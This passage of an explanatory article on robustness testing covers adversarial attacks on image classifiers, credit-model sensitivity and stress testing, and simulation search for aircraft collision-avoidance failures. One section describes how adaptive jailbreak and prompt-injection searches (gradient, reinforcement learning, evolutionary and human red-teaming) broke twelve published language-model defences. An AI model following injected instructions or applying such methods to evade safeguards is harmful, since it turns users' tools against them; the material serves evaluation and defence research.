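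*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network's response bends more often along the attack direction than along a random one, which contradicts the assumption that the network is roughly linear near each image. The arithmetic still explains how thousands of tiny changes can combine, but an attack that takes a single step may follow the wrong slope, so PGD takes several steps and recalculates the gradient at each one.

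### Image defences that only stopped known attacks

Mądry and colleagues defended their models with adversarial training. At each training step, they ran PGD against the current model and trained it on the altered images. Their CIFAR-10 model classified 46% of photographs correctly under their strongest attack. This was much better than earlier models, but far below the roughly 95% that an ordinary network gets on unaltered photographs.

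*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven of the defences worked by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient, often unintentionally.

A defence might use a filter that rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the classifier sees the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect after rounding, so the calculated gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. The classifier behind the filter may still be as easy to fool as before. The adaptive attack runs the image through the real filter but calculates the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged. This approximation is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. Against defences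 that alter the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially, while keeping to the limits each original paper had set. Accuracy on attacked images fell to 0% for several. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not hide the gradient, kept 47% accuracy.

By 2020, nearly all inventors of defences had learned to design attacks against their own work, but these attacks still missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen more defences from leading conferences, although almost all of the original papers had included adaptive tests. Many of those tests reused an attack designed for a different defence. Others searched for inputs that maximised a quantity that could be high even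 when the classifier was still right, so even a perfect search could have failed. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones in the original papers and needed no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that testers cannot automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis.

Researchers still need a standard way to compare models, so they use AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, reports that when AutoAttack's developers applied it to more than 50 defended models, accuracy was lower than originally claimed in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on it for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs with ten possible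 labels, with changes of up to 8 levels. Scores there have risen slowly. A 2019 model scores 59.5%, and the best score is at least about 71%, since the incomplete list on CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page includes a 2023 model at 71.1%.

Even these scores may be too high, because a newer attack that Talluri describes did better than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models. The scores also apply to only one kind of change. In another study that Talluri reviews, researchers tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When they counted only the worst result across the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. Hidden gradients are also still a problem. Defences that clean an image with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) looked strong until researchers in 2025 calculated the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly.

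### Twelve language-model defences

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against the user. An AI agent that can send messages or delete files could do serious damage if it followed hidden instructions.

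*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against these attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but their tests had typically used either fixed lists of old attack texts or general-purpose searches that had little computing power and were not tailored to the defence.

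The researchers defined three levels of access: full access to the model, access to its output scores, and access to its final text only. They placed no tight limit on computing power, since they wanted to know whether the defences worked at all and not how much it cost to break them. All their attacks followed the same loop, in which the attacker proposes texts, scores the system's responses, keeps the most promising texts and uses them to propose better ones. They ran it in four ways:

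- A gradient search adapted the image method to text. This is less reliable than with images, because text consists of separate words and a small change of wording can have large, unpredictable effects.
- In reinforcement learning, a second language model proposed texts, received a score for each, and updated its own parameters to score higher.
- An evolutionary search kept a pool of texts and had a language model suggest variations on the best ones.
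- More than 500 people attacked the systems in an online competition.

For each defence, the researchers chose the automated attack they thought most likely to succeed, and they generally kept the original paper's test tasks. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because the automated graders that judge success are also models that an attack can fool.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Automated attack | Success in the retest |
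|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Evolutionary search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Evolutionary search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective instruction | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
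| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Evolutionary search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Evolutionary search | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Evolutionary search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether an input distracts a model from a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the model's actions | Evolutionary search | 76%; 95% with full knowledge |

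One benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark. Training on a fixed set of attacks had taught the models to resist that set. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where adversarial training worked only when developers searched for new attacks throughout training.

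The MELON defence relies on the attacker not knowing about a hidden second run. The search succeeded in 76% of cases without that knowledge and in 95% with it, so keeping the design secret would have stopped only a minority of the attacks.

These percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use, and they can't be used to rank the defences because the tasks and attacks differed. The paper found filters somewhat useful in practice because they can block careless or opportunistic attackers. But a developer can't keep claiming that a defence stops prompt injection after someone has got past it in 19 cases out of 20.

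### What a failed attack supports

A successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but if an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. PGD finds a loss that an attacker can achieve, and the maximum possible loss may be higher. A model's measured accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on its accuracy against the best possible attacker, and a stronger attack could lower the 71% on CIFAR-10.

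A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if it would probably have succeeded against a weak model. Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack isn't working properly: a single step does better than a search of many steps, an attacker without the model's parameters does better than one who has them, or random noise finds errors that the gradient search misses. Success should also increase as the permitted change to the image gets larger, and reach 100% when the change is unlimited, since the attacker could then replace the picture entirely. If a defence still appears to resist at that point, it has probably disabled the attack.

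These checks can expose a weak test, but passing them doesn't prove that the test was strong. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as enough to prove that a defence doesn't hide its gradients, although some defences that do hide them show none of the signs.

For language models, a failed automated attack is even weaker evidence that a defence works. On a subset of the defences and tasks, Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A developer who ran only the search would therefore have missed the weakness in nearly a third of those cases. The comparison favours the humans because it pools the efforts of hundreds of people, but many people can also attack a public chatbot. Nasr and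 colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defence, and they advise inventors to spend time trying to break their own defences by hand.

### Certified robustness

Some researchers avoid the problem of weak attackers by proving that no change within a given limit can alter the model's answer. The best-known method for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common answer.

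The proof limits how much this vote can change when someone alters the image. Suppose a noisy copy gets the label "cat" with probability p, and let Φ be the cumulative bell curve, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Write p as Φ(a). If an attacker moves the image by a total distance r, then even in the worst case the probability of "cat" is still at least Φ(a − r/σ). "Cat" keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means as long as r is less than σa. The certified radius is therefore

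R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The distance r is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

Testers have to estimate p from samples. The rule of three works unusually well for this because testers generate the noise themselves, so the samples are independent and representative. If the model labels all 3,000 noisy copies "cat", p is at least 99.9% with 95% confidence. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × 3.09, or about 0.77.

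A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8 levels moves it a distance of about 1.74. The certified radius is smaller, covering a change of only about 3.5 levels to every value. To certify 8 levels at the same σ, testers would need nearly two trillion noisy copies of one photograph, all with the same label. More noise would extend the radius for a given p but would also make the photographs harder to classify.

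*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people can't see, and that smoothing takes a lot of computation. It also reports that adversarial training scales poorly to large models and gives little protection against kinds of change not used in training. According to the paper, no existing defence combines practical robustness, proof and scalability.

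A certificate also covers only the kind of change its theorem describes. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can move it much further than 0.77, though a person would hardly notice. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" that got past certified defences. The theorem still holds if such an attack uses changes outside the certified radius. A certified answer can also be wrong, since a model can be provably stable in calling a cat a dog. For a chatbot, even stating a useful theorem is hard, because an attacker can write anything and no small distance separates harmless requests from harmful ones.

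Proof is more practical for small networks with precisely defined inputs, such as the aircraft networks in a later section. Much of industry relies on testing. In *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, Awadid and Robert describe the procedure used by the French research programme Confiance.ai. Engineers set the largest acceptable change in a model's performance, alter the test data by a chosen amount and check whether the model stays within the limit. If it narrowly fails, they reduce the alteration until it passes, which shows how much the model can tolerate. The programme's tools include PGD as well as blur, noise and dead pixels. Awadid and Robert note that formal proof may not be feasible when a model is too complex or has no formal specification.

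### Whether deployed systems face such attackers

Robustness costs money and accuracy, and many companies may never meet an attacker who would make it worthwhile. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make this case with a simple model of costs. Suppose an ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of its inputs are attacks, and every attack succeeds. A robust model makes no more errors on attacks than on other inputs, but is somewhat less accurate overall. If every error costs the same, the robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least

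95% − (95% × 1%) = 94.05%

So a one-point drop in accuracy would be too much for the company, even without counting the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues say can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same, which Raff and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. A borrower who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, but a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, p is now the share of inputs that are attacks and A is the ordinary model's accuracy, their equation gives a break-even loss of accuracy of

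kpA / (1 − p + kp)

The company could give up 8.7 points of accuracy with k = 10 and 48 points with k = 100. These are upper limits, because the equation assumes that robust models do as well under attack as on ordinary inputs. A bank and a film-recommendation service could put their own costs into the equation and reach opposite conclusions.

Raff and colleagues argue more convincingly that attackers usually have easier options. Someone who has broken into a hospital to alter a scan could alter the patient's record instead. White-box attackers need so much access that the company has usually suffered an ordinary security failure already. Attacks with partial knowledge succeed far less often, at most 33% of the time in one study they cite, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. The argument is weaker when the attacker supplies the input, as when a fraudster sends an X-ray to an insurer.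 Raff and colleagues accept that black-box and partial-knowledge attacks of this kind are realistic.

Raff and colleagues also examined eight publicised cases, mostly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE, and found that several were academic demonstrations of attacks nobody had a clear reason to carry out. In the case with the clearest harm, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues argue that in-person registration and cryptographic keys would have been a better remedy than a more robust model. In another case, outsiders worked out which file contents the antivirus product Cylance treated as safe and used them to disguise malicious files. Raff and colleagues see robust machine learning as one of the few workable answers to this attack,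 because anyone can buy the product and take it apart. They place the case among those that outsiders disclosed to the company, where criminal use may never have been confirmed.

Eight cases are thin evidence either way. Companies have little reason to publicise successful attacks and may not notice them. Still, the record supports Raff and colleagues on many internal business systems, where outsiders can't submit inputs and have little to gain. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other firms' products. (A later section deals with attacks on credit models.)

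Public chatbots and agents seem to merit the same exception. They accept text from anyone, an attempt costs almost nothing, and Nasr and colleagues note that people regularly post successful attacks on social media. An attacker can carry out a prompt injection without access to the model by placing text in something it will read. Ordinary precautions, such as requiring a person to approve payments, are still worthwhile because they limit the damage when an attack works.

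For other systems, Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand to estimate how common attacks are. If 3,000 checked predictions contain no attack, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the share of predictions attacked. If an attack costs the same as an ordinary error, robustness would then be worth less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. If an attack costs 100 times as much, robustness could be worth up to 8.6 points. The bound assumes that the people checking would recognise an attack, and it no longer holds once someone finds a profitable one.

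## Credit models under sensitivity analysis and economic stress

A lender's default model uses facts about a borrower, such as income, debts and recent payments, to estimate the probability that the borrower will default, or fail to repay as agreed. Testers can run a sensitivity analysis by varying these facts. Banks also vary conditions across the whole economy in their calculations to estimate what a recession would cost them. Both exercises depend on the relationships inside the model, some of which stopped holding in 2020.

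### One input at a time

In the simplest method, the tester starts with a baseline borrower, changes one input at a time while keeping the others at their baseline values, and records each new probability. With 20 inputs and one new value for each, this takes 21 runs of the model, including the baseline run.

Hall and Burt (2019), in *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models*, call this kind of exercise "what-if" analysis and recommend it for every model. They also demonstrate a systematic search on an example credit-card model. When a customer's two most recent payments were both low, the model gave a very high probability of default. That may not always make sense, since a low payment can mean the customer is short of money or hardly used the card.

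If the tester makes the change smaller and smaller, the effect per unit of change becomes the local derivative, the slope of the output at that point. Gradient attacks follow the same kind of slope. Many credit models turn a weighted sum of the inputs, z, into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If input i has weight w, the slope is

∂p/∂x_i = w · p(1 − p)

Suppose w is 0.5 for every £10,000 of debt. Another £10,000 adds about one percentage point to the chance of default for a borrower at 2%, and about 12 points for a borrower at 50%. A derivative therefore describes one borrower, and a tester who checks only a typical customer will learn little about the risky ones. Models built from decision trees sort borrowers by thresholds, such as debt above £5,000, so their output moves in steps and the slope is zero nearly everywhere. To test these models, testers have to make changes large enough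 to cross a threshold.

### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based analysis lets all the inputs vary at once, over the whole range of borrowers. It divides the variance of the output, Y, among the inputs by means of Sobol indices. The first-order index of input X_i is

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

To find it, fix X_i at some value and average the output over all the other inputs. Then see how much this average moves as the fixed value changes. The total index is

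T_i = E[Var(Y | X_~i)] / Var(Y)

where X_~i means every input except X_i. Here the tester fixes everything else and measures how much the output still varies because of X_i alone, then averages over the fixed values. The total index includes the effects that X_i has only in combination with other inputs.

One simple risk score is f = X1 + X2·X3, where X1 is the borrower's household bills, X2 is the interest rate, and X3 is the borrower's net debt, which is negative for someone with savings. The inputs are independent, and each is rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The score multiplies X2 by X3 because a rate rise makes debtors riskier and savers safer.

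The product X2·X3 has mean 0 and variance 1 × 1 = 1, so the variance of f is 2. Averaging over the other inputs for a fixed X1 leaves X1, which has variance 1, so S_1 = 1/2. Averaging for a fixed X2 leaves X2 times the mean of X3, which is zero whatever the interest rate, so S_2 = 0. With X1 and X3 fixed, the remaining variance is X3², which averages 1, so the total index of X2 is T_2 = 1/2. By symmetry, S_3 = 0 and T_3 = 1/2.

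| Input | Effect of raising it by 1 from the baseline | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, household bills | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X2, interest rate | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X3, net debt | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Changing only the interest rate doesn't affect the model's output, because the baseline borrower has no net debt. Changing only the debt doesn't affect it either, because the baseline interest rate is at its average. A tester who varied one input at a time would therefore conclude that only household bills matter and would miss half the variance. The first-order indices also exclude that half, but they add up to only 0.5, which shows that some inputs interact. The total indices add up to 1.5 because the variance from the product of X2 and X3 is counted once for each of them.

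Real models are too complicated for this algebra, so testers estimate the indices by sampling. They draw N random borrowers and a second, independent set of N. For each input, they copy the first set but replace that input's values with those from the second set. Half the average squared change in the output, divided by the output's variance, estimates the total index. A similar comparison with the second set gives the first-order index. With k inputs, this takes N(k + 2) model runs, or 22,000 for 20 inputs and 1,000 borrowers. This takes little computing time for a credit model that runs in a fraction of a second.

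### When income and debt move together

The sampling method treats the inputs as independent, but people with high incomes usually have larger debts. If a tester mixes incomes and debts at random, some of the invented borrowers will earn £15,000 and owe £600,000. The training data may contain nobody like that, in which case the model's output for them is close to arbitrary but still counts towards the sensitivity indices.

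Sampling realistic borrowers removes that problem but changes what the indices mean. Suppose the risk score is debt minus income, both with mean 0 and variance 1. If they were independent, each would have a first-order index and a total index of 0.5. If their correlation is 0.8 instead, the variance of the score falls from 2 to 0.4, because high debts mostly come with high incomes. For a given debt, the average score is only 0.2 times the debt, so debt's first-order index is 0.04/0.4 = 0.1. Among people with the same income, the remaining variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so debt's total index is 0.36/0.4 = 0.9. The correlation causes the gap between 0.1 and 0.9, which a tester could mistake for a sign of interaction even though the formula contains none.

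If the model used income alone, debt would still have a first-order index of 0.64 because it is correlated with income, but its total index would be zero. This distinction matters in disputes over discrimination because a model can produce different results for two groups without using group membership. Whether an analysis reveals this depends on how it treats correlated inputs. *Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026) cites the Apple Card case of 2019, in which women appeared to receive lower credit limits than comparable men although gender was not an explicit input.

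Common explanation tools, such as SHAP, which divides a single prediction among the inputs, have the same weakness. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has warned that such tools assume inputs are independent or at least uncorrelated. The slides for the PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) compare 16 rankings of inputs, from four explanation methods and four types of model, with the true order. Three of the 16 gave second place to an input whose true rank was 35th or 36th. The PRA concluded that using these tools on a machine-learning model is likely to mislead. That seems too strong as a general rule, since several of the rankings correctly identified the top input. Testers can reduce the problem by treating income and debt as one group and varying them together, but they then can't tell which of the two matters.

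### Recalculating losses for a recession

In a scenario stress test, a bank or its supervisor sets a severe path for unemployment, interest rates and house prices over several years. The bank puts these values into its models, recalculates its losses and checks whether its capital would cover them. For each loan,

expected loss = probability of default × amount lost if the borrower defaults

Suppose a bank lends £180,000 on a £200,000 house, and the borrower has a 1% chance of defaulting within a year. A forced sale would raise 85% of the house's value, or £170,000, so the bank would lose £10,000 on a default. The expected loss is £100.

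In the scenario, unemployment rises from 4% to 10%, interest rates rise by two points, and house prices fall by 30%. If each point of unemployment adds 0.2 to z in the bank's model and each point of interest adds 0.1, the two rises together add 1.4, which raises the probability of default from 1% to about 3.9%. The house is now worth £140,000 and a forced sale raises £119,000, so a default costs £61,000. The expected loss per mortgage is about £2,400. On 100,000 such mortgages, the total expected loss rises from £10 million to £240 million.

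A combined shock to unemployment and interest rates would raise the expected loss on one mortgage by about £290, and a shock to house prices alone would raise it by £510. All three shocks together raise it by £2,300, nearly three times the sum of those increases, because the two effects multiply. Supervisors therefore set all the variables at once instead of adding up separate shocks.

The exercise tests the bank, using the model to measure the result. A result of £240 million is correct only if borrowers respond to unemployment as they did in the data behind the model, and a severe scenario may lie well outside those data. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* defines a model's "operating boundaries" as the range of data used to fit it, and tells banks to assume a higher risk of error beyond them. Its example is economic conditions under stress, which a scenario test has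 to use.

### What supervisors ask of banks

For fifteen years, the main American document on this subject was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011) issued the same text to the national banks it supervises. The guidance told banks, where appropriate, to check that small changes in inputs changed the output by the expected amount. It also told them to vary several inputs at once to look for unexpected interactions, try extreme values to find where the model became unreliable, and repeat the checks periodically after release. It added that banks that bought a model without seeing its code might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis.

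The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced that guidance. The new text does not use the terms "sensitivity analysis" or "stress testing". It mentions tests on data from other samples and later periods, comparisons of alternative assumptions, comparisons of predictions with real outcomes, and monitoring in use, and leaves the choice to each bank. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary machine-learning models but excludes generative AI and AI agents. It states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although the agencies may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

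An American bank can therefore skip testing for interactions and still follow the current text. Many banks will presumably keep testing for them, since they have already built the tools and a missed interaction can be expensive.

In its principles, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) says it wants developers to understand how sensitive a model's output is to its inputs and to explain this to the people who use it. Since 16 April 2026, the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), a set of minor amendments, has required banks with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements to assess their stress-test models against the same principles.

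The PRA held roundtables on machine-learning models with 21 firms in October 2025. In its slides, it warned that banks often test models on clean data and then use them in noisy or changing conditions, which makes the test results too optimistic (PRA, 2025).

### An attack on models from calm and volatile markets

Banks usually treat adversarial attacks and recessions as separate risks. In a December 2025 preprint, *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, Baviskar examines whether attacks do more damage when the economy is under stress.

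Baviskar sorted loans made in 2014 and 2015 through Lending Club, an American online lender, by the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility. She classed loans from days with a VIX below 15 as calm (166,027 loans) and those from days with a VIX above 20 as stressed (100,976). She trained a separate tree-based model on each group with the same settings, then attacked 2,000 test loans per group with projected gradient descent, changing each input by up to 0.1. The AUC fell by 0.0446 for the calm model (from 1.0000 to 0.9554) and by 0.0877 for the stressed one (from 1.0000 to 0.9123), which is 1.97 times as much.

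The perfect AUC before the attack is implausible, because nobody can predict default that well from a loan application. Baviskar attributes the score to how well the inputs separate defaulters from other borrowers, but most likely some inputs recorded events after the loan was made, such as money recovered from a defaulter. If so, no lender could use the attacked models, because those inputs would not be available when deciding whether to lend.

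Other measures in the same paper suggest the opposite. Accuracy fell by 40 percentage points for the calm model and 38 for the stressed one, while predicted loss per loan rose by $334 and $320 respectively. At one cut-off, the share of missed defaulters rose about three times as much for the stressed model, but the two test sets contain 348 and 364 defaulters, so the increases amount to 5 and 15 extra missed loans. Another cut-off, said to flag the riskiest 10% of loans, is reported as missing only 2.9% of defaulters, but when 17.4% of borrowers default, flagging 10% of loans must miss at least 42% of defaulters.

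The comparison also has only one model on each side. D'Amour and colleagues showed that two models from the same pipeline can differ this much under stress because of the random seed alone. Baviskar writes that the pattern was consistent across runs but gives no figures for them. And the stress was mild, since the United States had no recession in those two years and the default rate was 18.2% in the stressed group, compared with 17.4% in the calm one.

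The threat model is unrealistic too. At the middle cut-off, the attack made the models flag 44% to 50% of the borrowers who would repay, but a fraudster wants to look safe, and no honest applicant would alter a form to be refused. The attack also estimated slopes by changing inputs by 0.0001. In a tree-based model, a change that small will usually cross no threshold and give a slope of zero, so a better search might have caused more errors in either model.

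Baviskar also reports that the SHAP explanations changed more in the stressed model, and suggests monitoring them as an early warning. But she measured explanations and predictions under the same completed attack, so it isn't possible to tell from the data which would change first.

The question is still worth answering. A tester could train one model only on what a lender knows at the time of application, then test attacks on it using loans from before and during a real recession. The attacks should change only information an applicant could falsify, and only to make the applicant look safer. Repeating this with ten or twenty random seeds would show whether the difference between the two periods exceeded the ordinary variation between models.

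### Bank models in 2020

The pandemic brought Britain both a severe economic shock and unusual state support. Lenders let borrowers pause their mortgage payments. Under the Bounce Back Loan scheme, the government guaranteed 100% of each loan, and banks lent to businesses without assessing whether they were creditworthy.

These measures changed what a model's inputs meant. Hall and Burt's example model treated two low payments in a row as a strong sign of default, but a customer on an agreed payment holiday also pays little or nothing. The model could therefore overstate the risk of people who were coping. It could also understate the risk of others, because someone who would have missed three payments might finish the holiday with a clean record. Similarly, a job loss that would once have led to default within months might not do so while the borrower had no payments to make.

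In *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) report a Bank of England survey from August 2020 in which around 35% of banks said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models. Bholat and colleagues thought the likely cause was large movements in the economy, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance (allowing borrowers to delay payments). Banks had to recalibrate their traditional models after these movements too. Half the banks still said machine learning and data science had become more important to them, and none said they had become less important.

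The survey is good evidence that the problem was widespread, but not of how serious it was. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) reports that the survey covered only 26 banks, but these held about 88% of UK bank assets. About nine of them reported harm. The banks judged their own models and could describe the effect only as small or large. The question covered every use of machine learning, including customer service and the detection of money laundering, so the results give no separate figure for credit models. The survey also took place in August 2020, too early to know how many of the new loans would fail.

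### A change the model does not contain

Even a thorough sensitivity analysis could not have detected this problem. S_i and T_i depend only on the model, f, and the distribution of its inputs, so they do not measure whether real borrowers still behave as f predicts. If the mix of borrowers had stayed the same, a bank that ran the analysis in January 2020 and again in August would have got identical indices, even though the link between unemployment and default had changed.

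The scenario test has the same gap. The bank in the mortgage example can conclude that it would lose £240 million if unemployment reached 10% and borrowers responded as they had in the past, but in 2020 policy changed how borrowers responded.

Testers can vary the relationship between an input and the result as well as the inputs. In the mortgage example, each point of unemployment adds 0.2 to z. Changing this to 0.3 raises the expected loss in the scenario from £2,400 to about £4,200 per mortgage, and changing it to zero lowers the loss to about £740. The bank learns more from this than from varying the inputs alone, because it can see how much the loss depends on that one number and therefore which relationship to watch. But someone has to choose the range. If estimates from past recessions had run from 0.15 to 0.25, few testers would have thought of trying zero, and nothing in the model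 could have led them to it.

A bank can discover such a change only by comparing the model's predictions with what borrowers do or by noticing that the rules have changed. In 2021, the Bank of England called for more continuous monitoring in place of one-off validation. Four years later, the PRA still thought banks were checking machine-learning models too rarely, and warned that six months between checks might be too long for models that update themselves. Defaults also take months to appear, so even a bank that checks every week may find out late. The PRA suggested approving a simpler fallback model in advance, so that a bank can switch to it if its main model deteriorates suddenly.

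## Searching simulations for rare failures in aircraft collision avoidance

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, gives the pilot an instruction, called an advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". Large airliners have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) since the 1990s. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed a successor, ACAS X, to reduce both collisions and unnecessary alerts. Developers have to look for the remaining failures in simulations because jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025).

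TCAS follows hand-written rules, while ACAS X looks up its advisories in tables that engineers computed by dynamic programming. They assigned penalties to collisions and alerts, modelled how aircraft are likely to move, and worked backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the advisory with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. These tables are not a learned model, but an experimental version of ACAS Xu, the variant for drones, replaces them with neural networks.

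### The cost of plain simulation

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to simulate random encounters and count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, then N runs produce pN failures on average. For rare failures, the standard deviation of the count is about √(pN), so the relative error is

√(pN) / pN = 1/√(pN)

An error of 10% requires pN = 100, and therefore

N = 100/p

For a one-in-a-million failure, that is 100 million runs. Since 10% is only one standard error here, a tester who wants to be within 10% of the true rate with 95% confidence needs nearly 400 million. (Three million clean runs would be enough to bound the rate at one in a million by the rule of three, but not to measure it.)

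The developers of ACAS X ran simulations on nearly this scale and counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the results for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. In the largest set, of 75 million encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS and 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS Xa, a reduction of 17%. In two other sets, the reductions were about 20% and 54%.

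### A search that controls the pilots

These counts measure how often near collisions happen in the simulation. Lee and colleagues also wanted to know how these near collisions happen and which are most likely. Their method, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. They used it on prototypes of ACAS Xa and reported the results to the development team.

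The simulator advances one second at a time. For each aircraft, a sensor model passes measurements to the collision avoidance system, which may issue an advisory. A pilot model then sets the controls, and the aircraft moves. In two-aircraft encounters, the starting positions and speeds come from a statistical model of US air traffic based on radar data, and are chosen to make a near collision likely. The sensors have no noise. Pilots always follow advisories, starting exactly five seconds after the first and three seconds after each later one.

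The only remaining randomness is in how the pilots turn and accelerate throughout, and in how they climb or descend when they are not following an advisory. The search controls these disturbances.

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state the researchers could not see or set. The search therefore controls the disturbances indirectly, by choosing a seed for the simulator's random number generator each second. The same seeds reproduce the same encounter, so the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying them.

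### The reward and the tree search

The search tries to maximise a total reward with three parts:

- a large fixed reward, if the encounter ends in a near collision
- −d, if it ends without one, where d is the distance at closest approach
- log p(x | s) at each step before the end, where p(x | s) is the probability density of disturbance x in state s

The distance term steers the search towards closer encounters until it finds a near collision. After that, the search can improve the total only by making the path more likely. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so the most likely failure path has the best total.

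Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of the moments it has visited and the seeds it has tried at each. It repeats these steps:

1. Start at the beginning of the encounter. At each moment already in the tree, either try a new random seed or reuse the one with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward that followed that seed, N is the number of visits to the moment, n is the number of times the search has used the seed, and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds it has rarely tried.
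2. On reaching a moment that is not in the tree, add it.
3. Choose random seeds from there until the encounter ends.
4. Update the averages along the path, and save the path if its total is the best so far.

There are so many possible seeds that the search could try a new one every time and never identify the promising ones. It therefore adds a seed at a given moment in the simulation only if it has tried fewer than 0.5 × N^0.85 seeds there, where N is the number of times it has visited that moment. After 100 visits, the limit is about 25 seeds.

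For each two-aircraft encounter, the researchers repeated these steps 2,000 times. They also compared the tree search with random sampling, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. The tree search found more near collisions as the time increased, while random sampling found none in the 100 encounters.

### Near collisions in the prototype

The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. In others, an aircraft turned unusually fast, suddenly climbed or dived towards the other, or moved against its advisory before complying. Most combined several factors. Lee and colleagues judged the sudden manoeuvres even rarer than their model predicted, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that the simulator leaves out.

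With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, including one that exposed a design problem. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, telling one to climb and the other to descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it. In rare cases, all three receive conflicting messages and are given the same climb rate, so they gain no vertical separation. This is good evidence that the search can find real design faults, although the development team already knew about this one and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it.

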